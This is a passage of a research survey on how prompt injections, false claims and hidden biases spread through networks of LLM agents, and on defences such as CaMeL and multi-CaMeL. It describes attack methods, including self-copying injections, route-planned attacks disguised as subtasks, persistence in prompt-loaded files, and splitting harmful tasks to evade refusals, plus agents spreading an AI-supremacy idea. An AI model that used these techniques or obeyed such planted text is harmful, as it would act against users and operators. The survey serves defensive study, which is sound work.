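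The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how the range of safe designs can disappear when agents are easy to persuade. Errors shared between copies of one model would narrow the range further, because more votes would be needed for the same accuracy. The formula also assumes that the amount an agent sends along each link doesn't depend on how many links it has. If every agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, R no longer depends on k. The original assumption seems more realistic for software that can copy one message to every reader without sending any of them less.

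### Ten thousand simulated agents

A hub can have many more links in a large network than in a team of six. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention in a population of 10,000. The agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each say one of two words, such as "old" and "young", and succeed if they say the same one. Each agent remembers only its last five conversations. After enough conversations, the whole population can settle on one word without anyone coordinating it.

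Passaro and colleagues used extracted policies because querying a language model for every conversation would cost too much. In earlier work, Flint and colleagues had described every possible memory to a model and recorded the probability that it would say each word. An agent that remembers five conversations and chooses between two words has 1,365 possible memories, including shorter ones from early in the game. Each simulated agent looks up its current memory in a table of these memories and picks a word using the recorded probabilities. The tables came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

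This method can show how a model's habits affect a large network, and Flint and colleagues confirmed that its results closely match simulations with the real models. It can't show how agents respond to an argument, because each message is a single word. Neither word is true or false, so there is no correct answer for an agent to defend. The agents also keep no record of who said what. A real agent with the same few neighbours might notice that one of them never changes its word and start to ignore it.

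In the attack tests, the population started in agreement on one word, and a group of committed agents always said the other. The critical share is the smallest fraction of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the most uneven network, agents had between four and 100 links, with an average of 8.6. The median critical share there was 3% when the committed agents held the places with the most links (hubs), 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the places with the fewest links. The mean for hubs was 9%, so in some cases an attacker needed a much larger share than 3%. In every case tested, hubs were at least as good a choice for the attacker as random places.

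Much of the hubs' influence seems to come from how often they talk. The simulation picks a link at random and has the two agents it connects talk, so an agent with 50 links talks about ten times as often as one with five. The formula for the distribution of links gives the share of all participant slots, two per conversation, that any group of agents fills. The table lists that share next to the median critical share. On the second network, few agents have many more links than the minimum of four.

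| Network | Committed agents' places | Median critical share of agents | Approximate share of places in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | Most links | 2.6% | 16% |
| Very uneven | Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Very uneven | Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Most links | 6.4% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Fewest links | 15.4% | 13% |

The attacker needs nearly the same share of conversations wherever the committed agents sit in the network. The match is approximate because each median pools 88 combinations of model, word pair and direction of attack. But it suggests that limiting how often any one agent speaks could protect a network about as well as removing its hubs, at least when agents influence one another by repetition.

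For most of the models, it took more randomly placed committed agents to overturn a word in a fully connected population than in a sparse one. To overturn the word that Phi-4 agents tend to prefer, the committed agents had to make up a median of 29% of the population when everyone could talk to everyone, and 13% when each agent had four neighbours. Llama agents showed the opposite pattern for their preferred words, with 24% needed in the fully connected population and 31% in the sparse one, so density has no single effect even in this simple game.

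Restricting contact can also change the outcome when nobody attacks. Given the words "she" and "he", a fully connected population of 10,000 GPT-4o agents settled on "she" in every run. When Passaro and colleagues limited each agent to four neighbours, 95% of the runs ended with "he".

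## Experiments on the spread of injected instructions

An injected instruction spreads only if each agent that reads it obeys it and copies it well enough for the next agent to obey. Distance in the network should therefore matter more for instructions than for false answers. Experiments since 2024 mostly support this, except when attackers design the instruction to spread over longer distances.

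### Does an injection have to copy itself?

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying injected instructions with ones that don't copy themselves. They put both kinds into web pages, PDFs and emails, which a chain of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents processed. The self-copying version included an instruction for every agent to pass on the whole text. The simpler version included an instruction for the first agent to give the second a command, but none for the second to repeat it.

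When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, injected instructions that did not copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went further, but they succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the complete history. With complete histories, copying gave attacks on GPT-4o an advantage of only 14% in scams, malware and manipulated content. In data theft, the non-copying instructions did about 8% better in lines of more than three agents. A complete history already gives every agent the injected text, so copying it is an unnecessary step that agents can get wrong.

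GPT-3.5 stopped more attacks than GPT-4o, but often by accident. In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, made an error or copied the text incompletely. A team of agents that relies on such failures for its safety will lose that protection when the operator installs a better model.

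### Random meetings in a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also built a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent had its own memory, and one began with the malicious instruction. The table shows how long the infection took to reach every agent. If each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number of infected agents can at most double every turn, which gives the minimum time in the last column.

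| Agents in the town | Turns until all were infected | Minimum possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30 | about 7 | 5 |
| 40 | about 10 | 6 |
| 50 | about 11 | 6 |

The infection grew almost exponentially at first and slowed as clean partners became scarce, a pattern called logistic growth. Lee and Tiwari conclude that it spreads more efficiently in larger towns, because the number of turns needed fell from 47% of the population to 21% as towns grew. But infections that doubled every turn would also produce that fall, since a town twice the size would need only one more turn. Compared with the minimum number of turns that doubling allows, the infection spread more slowly in the larger towns.

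With the same pattern of random meetings, an infection could die out or spread to every agent, depending on an importance score that doesn't appear in the communication graph. An agent brought only three memories into a conversation, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were, and a language model rated their importance from 1 to 10. It gave the malicious text 1.9 on average, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line aimed at the rating model, the rating rose to 10 and the infection took over every town.

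*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) took random pairwise contact to a much larger scale. According to its title, a single image can jailbreak a million agents (make them break their safety rules) "exponentially fast". Even if the number of infected agents doubled every round, reaching a million would take 20 rounds. The agents didn't have to rewrite the attack, because their software stored the image and retrieved it unchanged. *Mind Viruses* distinguishes this kind of spread from cases in which one agent persuades another to adopt an idea. How fast a stored image spreads is therefore poor evidence of how fast instructions spread when each model has to copy them in its own output.

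### Labels that name the sender

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed putting the sender's name in front of every message from another agent, so that the receiving agent wouldn't mistake it for a request from the user. This origin tag lowered the attack success rate by only 5% on its own. Combining it with an order never to modify the user's instructions brought the rate down to 3%, and combining it with a special symbol that marks text from other agents stopped every attack.

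The symbol alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attacks got through after Lee and Tiwari changed the planted text to neutralise it. This is a reason for caution about the combined defence, since they report no comparable attempt to defeat the symbol and the tag together. They also acknowledge that automatically generated attacks can get past defences like theirs. Ye and colleagues later found that role tags barely affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking, which also makes it doubtful that a name at the start of a message would remain an effective defence.

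### A layout that stops one attack and carries another

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) first tested two published attacks, one of which uses a malicious pop-up on a web page. The attacks succeeded against single agents between 37% and 77% of the time, depending on the model, but never succeeded against three multi-agent frameworks running the same models. The comparison favors the multi-agent frameworks, because an attack on a single agent counted as successful if the agent clicked the pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a framework counted only if it led to something harmful, such as deleting a file.

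Still, LangManus, a framework arranged roughly as a chain, stopped the pop-up's instructions at the browsing agent. Liang and colleagues then wrote an injection that looked like an ordinary part of the task, and the agents passed it along by following the team's own procedure. The browsing agent reported it to a supervisor, which passed it to a planner. The planner decided that a system file had to be deleted and told the file manager to delete it.

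They developed this approach into an attack called TOMA, which plans a route from an exposed agent to a privileged one and tailors the planted text to the agents in between. It succeeded 40% to 78% of the time across the three frameworks and five topologies, and in 85% of trials on two existing applications, one for research and one for trading. A prototype defence that adjusts how much agents trust one another blocked 94.8% of these attacks in preliminary tests.

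TOMA doesn't require the attacker to know the topology in advance. The attacker can learn it by questioning the system from outside, because cooperative agents reveal their roles and who reports to whom. Keeping the topology secret is therefore weak protection for a system that answers outsiders, though a system that only its owner can query would not leak it this way.

### How much does each link transmit?

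TOMA chooses a route by estimating how strongly an agent's neighbours influence it. The estimate is the average contamination of the neighbours the agent reads, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to a power above one, such as 1.4. An agent that reads only one neighbour, which is fully infected, gets the maximum influence of 1. If it also reads one clean neighbour, the influence is 0.5^1.4 = 0.38, and with five clean ones it is 0.08. Extra links to clean agents therefore offer protection under this rule, but the rule is an assumption of the attack planner and was not measured.

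Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, assume the opposite and then fit their formula to experiments. They tracked a false claim, not an injected instruction, but their figures are useful here because they separate the chance of transmission on each link from the number of links. In their model, each infected agent that an agent reads has an independent chance β of convincing it in every round. With m infected sources, the chance of adoption is

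1 − (1 − β)^m

Uninfected colleagues have no effect in this formula. A second parameter, δ, is the chance that an agent that has accepted the claim later drops it. The last column of the table applies the fitted values of β to a team of seven with one infected agent.

| Topology | β | Share of agents with the claim at the end | Expected converts in the first round, seven agents |
|---|---|---|---|
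| Chain | 0.92 | 92% | 0.9 from an end, 1.8 from the middle |
| Star | 0.67 | 100% | 0.7 from the outside, 4.0 from the hub |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 98% | 2.2 |

β is much lower in the mesh than in the other topologies. It should be about the same in all of them if clean agents made no difference, so this suggests that many honest messages weaken a false one. Yu and colleagues' results in *NetSafe* also suggested this when there was one attacker, but Niu and colleagues found no weakening when they changed only the number of links. Xie and colleagues also tried another formula, which gave 1.00 for both chain and star and 0.39 for the mesh, so the low value for the mesh is more reliable than the difference between the other two. Weaker links only delayed the claim, which still reached nearly the whole mesh.

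Xie and colleagues derive a threshold as well. A claim planted in a few agents grows at first if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ is the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. For seven agents with two-way links, ρ is about 1.8 in a chain, 2.4 in a star and 6 in a mesh. The left side is then at least 1.6 in all three, while the fitted δ is never above 0.025, because agents almost never gave up the claim. With values like these, even two agents that read each other would exceed the threshold. If all links run one way without loops, ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth, but a claim planted at the start can still travel to the end. The threshold therefore can't tell a designer whether a particular privileged agent is safe.

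Their own defence traces each claim back through the messages that carried it and intervenes when the claim starts to spread. It prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs.

### A bias that filters can't see

An agent can also influence the agents that read its messages without stating anything that a filter would recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) relied on the fact that a language model told to love a certain number may also start to prefer a certain animal. They tested all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effect on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They told the first of six agents in a chain to love one of these numbers and to share its enthusiasm. Afterwards, they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

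The first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The ratio was 6 for the next agent and about 2 for the last one, although the word "lion" appeared in none of the analysed messages. The comparison with random numbers is needed because talking about any number changed the answers. The best numbers had a statistically significant effect on the last agent for only three of the ten animals. Letting the conversation run back up the chain made no significant difference.

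The practical harm was small. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues chose numbers that made the first agent more truthful or less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. The third agent scored 74.2% on average after the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after the "deceitful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered the score much more than the choice of number did.

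A filter that looks for commands or false statements would miss this kind of influence. A link limited to yes or no would block it, but one that can carry any number might not. Mixing models should also help. The association between a number and an animal differs from model to model, so an agent running a different model could adopt the number without the preference associated with it.

### One extra hop in a coding team

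*Mind Viruses* includes a more direct test of topology. Six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns, and one of them had instructions to spread an idea. Some ideas were harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. In one layout, the infected agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. An agent counted as infected if its memory file at the end clearly promoted the idea.

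When the infected agent could reach every other agent directly, the harmless ideas spread in nearly all the models tested. The AI-supremacy idea spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Restricting the infected agent to one contact kept adoption low for every idea, usually because the idea failed to spread from that contact to another agent.

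This is good evidence that a single extra hop can help, with two reservations. First, much of the spread in the open layout came directly from the original agent, which could keep messaging everyone for the whole run, so the comparison is partly between one agent's repeated attempts and infection passed from agent to agent. Second, the experimenters had used another model to improve the planted instructions over several generations, scoring each version by how well it spread in the open layout, so the instructions had not been selected for surviving being passed on.

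The agents also shared one machine, and *Mind Viruses* notes that an attacker who controls any agent in such a team already has access to that machine. Restricting which agents can message each other may therefore make little difference in a team like this, because it protects a privileged agent only if that agent's tools and files are separate too.

### What happens when the attacker plans for distance

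The second set of experiments in *Mind Viruses* did select planted texts for how far they spread. Agents on separate machines met in pairs, exchanged messages for ten turns each and then lost their conversation history, so an infection could survive only in files the agent had saved. The experimenters scored each version of the planted text over two hops, then let the best versions spread further.

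This time, distance barely affected the infection rate. For instructions to perform an action, from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files, the rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed about level. The most successful texts included an instruction to copy them word for word. When agents used their own words, the message often kept spreading but its idea changed. For instance, a message about AI rights turned into a general custom of treating the next agent as real. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by contrast, agents tended to keep the attacker's goal but drop the instruction to spread it.

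An injected instruction with a steady infection rate will probably die out in a long line of agents but can spread through a crowd. If each hop succeeds 55% of the time, the instruction has a 3% chance of getting through six hops in a single line (0.55⁶). But if every infected agent meets two others, it infects 1.1 of them on average, and the number of infected agents grows. A chain therefore still gives some protection against text designed to spread over many hops, provided that each agent has only one reader and the attacker gets only one try.

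### Files that load into every later prompt

The 55% figure comes from agents that had saved the planted text in the file describing their character and goals. Agents could edit this file, and the software inserted it into the model's standing instructions at the start of every session. Agents that saved the text in an ordinary file instead rarely passed it on.

| Where the agent saved the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because of the spreader | Failed because of the target |
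|---|---|---|---|---|
| File loaded into every prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference arose before the target had read anything, because an agent that started without the text in its standing instructions often overlooked or dismissed it and never tried to spread it. At a 17% chance of infection per encounter, each infected agent would have to meet about six others to keep the infection spreading, compared with two at 55%.

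Making the file read-only for the agent would cut this path without removing any link between agents. But it might not bring the rate down to 17%, because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that saved it elsewhere may have been less convinced to begin with. Ordinary files can also carry an infection, as Cross reported of OpenAI's self-replicating injections.

### A short warning, and other things that changed the result

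In *Mind Viruses*, adding a paragraph to agents' standing instructions that warned about self-spreading ideas made the agents almost completely immune. The protection held even when the experimenters improved the planted text against agents that had the warning. Some of these agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the planted text.

Adding a warning takes so little effort that any operator should consider it. But the warning tested here described exactly the kind of attack used in the experiment, and the experimenters say that existing jailbreak techniques might succeed where their method failed. TOMA's planted text is also quite different, since it is disguised as a normal subtask and contains no appeal to join a cause. It is unclear whether the warning would help against it.

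Idle agents were infected more easily than busy ones, mostly because busy agents forgot to pass the text on. Presenting the messages as coming from a social network made agents more suspicious. On a simulated network where agents read one another's posts, the same method produced no text that spread. Other posts diluted the message, and agents that did adopt it reposted weaker versions. Only a hybrid attack, in which an install script also overwrote the agent's standing instructions, spread moderately well. Infection can therefore remain limited even when many agents read the same channel.

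More capable models weren't always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions even when they were already in its own file, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, so a model's resistance to one kind of planted text is a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

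### When the user is the attacker

The malicious-user tests by Hagag and colleagues measure how dividing up a task weakens the agents' refusals, not how infection spreads. The table shows the share of 100 harmful browser tasks that each of the six models completed, alone and in teams with four specialists.

| Model | One agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
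| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The star was clearly the worst topology for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. Llama did worst in the mesh, but only by one task. For the other three models, the differences are too small to rank the topologies.

The star's poor result comes from how it divides the work. GPT-4o completed 5% of the harmful tasks when the orchestrator gave the whole plan to one worker, and 38% when it split the job between two specialists, so that each saw only a harmless-looking piece. Shared memory, which lets agents see one another's full history, did not reliably fix this. In the star, it raised completion of harmful tasks from 35% to 45% for Llama and lowered it from 3% to 1% for GPT-5.4.

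GPT-5.4 was less safe at operating a desktop computer. It completed five of 44 harmful tasks in the chain and three each in the star and the mesh. A single GPT-5.4 agent also completed five, so the teams were no worse than one agent. The chain had the highest rate for all three models on the desktop tasks and for both models on the coding tasks. Most of these gaps are a few tasks, but they go in the same direction, which suggests that the ranking depends on the kind of work as well as the model. Hagag and colleagues think that the sequence of design, coding, review and testing makes a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later agents.

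### Which topology effects recur

Extra hops reduced the spread in several unrelated designs: pipelines with partial histories, the chain with a hidden preference, and the coding team in which the infected agent had one contact. How much they reduced it depended heavily on the attacker. Text tuned to spread over many hops lost little effectiveness with each hop, and TOMA, using a route planned through several agents, reached its goal in at least 40% of trials. Tests with plain injections will therefore underestimate the risk in a long chain.

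There is good evidence that hubs are dangerous when false claims spread, including from where *NetSafe* placed its attacker, but the evidence is much weaker for injected instructions. Weckbecker and colleagues expect hubs to be especially vulnerable to hidden preferences, but they tested only chains. The star in Hagag and colleagues' experiments did badly because of how its orchestrator split up tasks, which would be a problem even if agents couldn't infect each other.

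The ranking of star, chain and mesh varies across these studies with the model, the task, and whether the experimenters counted converted agents or completed actions. The model often mattered more than the layout. In the same star layout, Qwen3-VL completed 37% of the harmful browser tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 3%.

Only the absence of a path protects an agent whatever the model and however well the attacker has prepared the text.

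## Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Privilege separation lets a team of agents read untrusted text without giving an attacker a path to its tools. One component decides which actions to take and never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Keeping untrusted text out of the team entirely would also block that path, but then the team couldn't answer email or search the web.

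### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant made of two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. One model, the planner, takes instructions from the user and can use tools. The other, the isolated reader, processes untrusted text and has no access to tools. The assistant summarises an email as follows.

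1. The planner requests the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1 and gives the planner only the name.
2. The planner requests a summary of VAR1. The controller copies the email into the reader's prompt.
3. The controller stores the reader's summary as VAR2 and again gives the planner only the name.
4. The planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

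An injected instruction may take over the reader, but the reader can only write text, and the planner never receives that text. Willison allows one exception, which is when the reader has to choose from a fixed list of categories. Software can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner. He treats everything else the reader writes as dangerous, no matter how many models have reworked it.

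Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. The planner also treats everything the user enters as trusted, so an injection reaches it if the user pastes one from a web page.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found another weakness (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). In their example, which Willison recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The planner correctly decides to look up both and send the document. But the reader has to extract the address from the notes, and planted text can make it return the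 attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, although the planner never read the injection and its plan was what the user wanted.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to prevent this. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the meeting time that Priya suggests in her latest email and to send her an invitation, and gives Priya's address. CaMeL's planner would write a program along these lines:

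```
email = latest_email(sender="priya@example.com")
time  = isolated_reader("When does this email propose to meet?",
                        email, format=DateTime)
send_invitation(to="priya@example.com", time=time, title="Meeting")
```

The request then passes through five stages.

1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole program, in a restricted version of Python, before any component opens the email.
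2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the email came from.
3. The isolated reader receives the question and the email, and has to answer with a date and time.
4. The interpreter tags this answer as well, because it derives from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the inputs with a policy. A policy for invitations might accept a time from an email but require the address to come from the user. Both conditions hold here, so the invitation goes out.

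If the user had asked the assistant to invite whoever the email suggests, the address would have come from the email, and the interpreter would block the invitation or ask the user to approve it. The same check catches the attacker's address in Bob's case, if the user notices that the address is wrong.

Willison points out that this separation can also protect privacy. The planner needs a capable model, but it sees only the user's request. A smaller model on the user's device could read the mail, so the company that runs the larger model would never receive it.

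### Which links vanish

In an ordinary assistant, the same model reads the email and sends the invitation. The table shows how CaMeL changes the communication graph, counting the isolated reader as a node even though it has no tools.

| Link | Ordinary assistant | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| From the email to the model that chooses actions | Any text | None |
| From the email to the isolated reader | No separate reader | Any text |
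| From the isolated reader to the planner | No separate reader | None |
| From the model that reads the email to the invitation | Any text | A date and time |
| From the invitation to the recipient's agent | Any text | A date, a time and a fixed title |

The link from the reader to the invitation remains, but it carries little information. If meetings can start only on the hour or half hour between nine and five, on the five weekdays of one week, the reader has 16 × 5 = 80 possible answers, so the link carries about six bits (log₂ 80 ≈ 6.3). An attacker can use those bits to pick the wrong time, but can't fit an instruction into them.

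A format limits what a link can carry only if it leaves little room for words. A meeting-title field that accepts any string still allows free text. Even an email address can contain words before the @ sign, which would matter if a language model later read it.

The last row of the table concerns other agents, such as Priya's assistant, which may read the invitation when it arrives. If the planner had asked the reader to write an agenda based on the email, the invitation could carry an injection to Priya's assistant, even though the planner never read the agenda. Keeping a planner away from untrusted text therefore protects that planner, but the agents that read its output need their own protection.

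### Fixing the plan or fixing the format

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that limit what an injection can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The strictest design lets the model choose from a short list of predefined actions and never shows it the results.

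In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then write an email to the boss's address. The same agent can then read the calendar, but the software refuses any call that isn't in the plan. An injection in a calendar entry therefore can't add a recipient or open another file, but it can still rewrite the body of the email however the attacker likes.

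The map-reduce pattern restricts the text instead. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate, isolated reader opens each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make its own reader answer yes, as a fake invoice could, but it can't affect how the other readers classify their files. The design works only if ordinary software attaches the chosen files, because a model that read them to write the email would be exposed to the injection again.

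A fixed format lets the planner safely see the answer and decide what to do next. A plan-first agent has to make all its decisions in advance, but it can handle free text, such as a summary or a translation, that no short format could hold. CaMeL combines the two. Its program can pass free text between tools without showing it to the planner, and it can also require the reader to answer in a narrow format. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. Their designs provide security by limiting the tasks an agent can do.

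### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is the usual benchmark for such defences. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank account and travel booking (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The benchmark plants injections in data the agent may retrieve, such as an email from an unknown sender (*PromptArmor*, 2025). Software then compares the final state of the simulated environment with the states the user and the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

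Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises their result as removing nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirmed the security result but found a much larger loss of performance.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on every setting except the office workspace. The table totals their results across 57 tasks and 389 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal, using the benchmark's standard injection.

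| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 50% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 39% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With CaMeL, Gemini and DeepSeek failed more than half of the tasks they could complete without it. Claude Haiku failed 17 of its 40 and showed no measurable security gain, because it had already resisted all but one of the standard injections without CaMeL.

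Ma and colleagues also had another model rewrite the injections repeatedly, based only on which ones had succeeded. The PIGuard filter had blocked every standard injection against GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the rewritten ones got through. None of the rewritten injections succeeded against CaMeL in the banking and Slack settings with any of five models. The few successes were in travel booking, possibly because many tasks there depend on hotel and restaurant reviews, where planted text can change a recommendation without changing the plan.

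In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's task completion on the banking tasks. These checks stop the attack on Bob's document, so an operator who switches them off to get more work done is left with roughly the protection of the two-model pattern. The benchmark probably exaggerates the drop somewhat, since a real user could approve some of the actions that a policy blocks.

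CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, an industrial maintenance benchmark in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. To get these results, they had to add a description of the output format to every tool, because the planner writes code to process a tool's output before seeing that output.

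CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which used the same model as planner and reader, reports that CaMeL took significantly longer than defences that only add to the prompt or filter the input.

### Faults in the interpreter

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found two ways it doesn't. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some limit. An unchanged variable also reveals something about the balance. But CaMeL tags the variable only on the branch the program takes, so it can treat the unchanged variable as public.

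The other fault is in the software that surrounds the interpreter and reruns a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it. A single bit rarely matters, but enough attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Both faults let private data out, but neither by itself lets instructions reach a single agent's planner. The faults look repairable. Garby and colleagues built an agent on an interpreter whose security properties they proved with a computer. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

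### What an injection can still change

Privilege separation limits which actions an injection can cause, but it does not protect against false claims, so an attacker would keep some influence even if the interpreter were perfect. For example, the email from Priya might be a forgery that proposes a time when the user should be elsewhere. The invitation would have the right recipient and the planned format, and no policy could detect that the time was wrong.

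An attacker can do more when a plan has branches. Suppose the planner writes a program that sends a contract if a customer's email accepts the offer and a reminder if it doesn't. The customer's text then determines which one is sent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls malicious use of this influence branch steering. The paper covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose planner has to write branches for many situations it can't see. A fake button can lead such an agent into a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose but that is dangerous in the circumstances.

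*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes using approved maps of websites to control which operations an agent can perform on them. It leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request. Another open problem is how a planner that sees nothing can recover from a situation it didn't expect.

For some requests, the planner can't write a useful plan without reading untrusted text. In AgentDojo, for example, one user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Such requests are also the easiest to attack. In Ma and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o mini without a defence, the standard injection succeeded in 88% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and in 43% when the user had specified everything. Only four of their 57 AgentDojo tasks leave the action open, so the benchmark results are weak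 evidence of how CaMeL would handle such requests.

If a designer lets the planner read the to-do list, an attacker can again reach the tools through the planner. A narrower option would be to have the isolated reader match each item to one of a small, fixed set of harmless actions. The attacker could then influence only which of those actions is chosen.

Someone also has to write and update the policies. A strict policy interrupts the user with approval requests, and people who see many of these tend to approve them without reading. Willison doubts ordinary users can manage this, and says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself despite two decades in the field.

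Finally, the planner has to rely on the descriptions of its tools, because it writes its program from them. Jing and colleagues warn that such descriptions can bias a model's decisions before it uses any tool. An operator who installs a stranger's tool may therefore let that stranger influence the planner directly.

### When several agents each have a planner

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL in a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each agent ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no policies. The user asked the team to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The experimenters had planted an instruction in the applicant database to also send the data to an outside address.

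The planners of the database agent and the orchestrator never received the planted text, and their programs were the same with and without it. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into the request it sent to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and planned an extra email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handles as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next.

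They prove that the problem is general for teams arranged in a tree, where agents call the agents below them and receive their answers. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If it has an agent below it, some user request will lead it to put that data into its instructions to the lower agent. If it has an agent above it, the higher agent can receive the data in one answer and include it in its next instruction. Either way, a planner reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that agents are free to write such instructions, so it doesn't apply if a designer takes that freedom away.

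The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every call to another agent into a message and a set of named values. The receiving planner reads only the message. Its program can fetch the values later and pass them to a tool or an isolated reader. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, even if the tool is trusted. Each value keeps its tags when it moves to another agent, so policies can apply to the whole team.

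To compare the designs, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of two to four specialists under an orchestrator. The table shows attack success rates across 949 attacked runs for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
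| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL in each agent stopped almost every attack, and multi-CaMeL's advantage comes from only nine attacks in 4,745 runs. All nine crossed between agents in the way just described. Planted text designed to cross that boundary would probably succeed more often, as it did with the applicant database. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL may reflect the weakness of the benchmark's attacks more than the model's ability to resist better ones.

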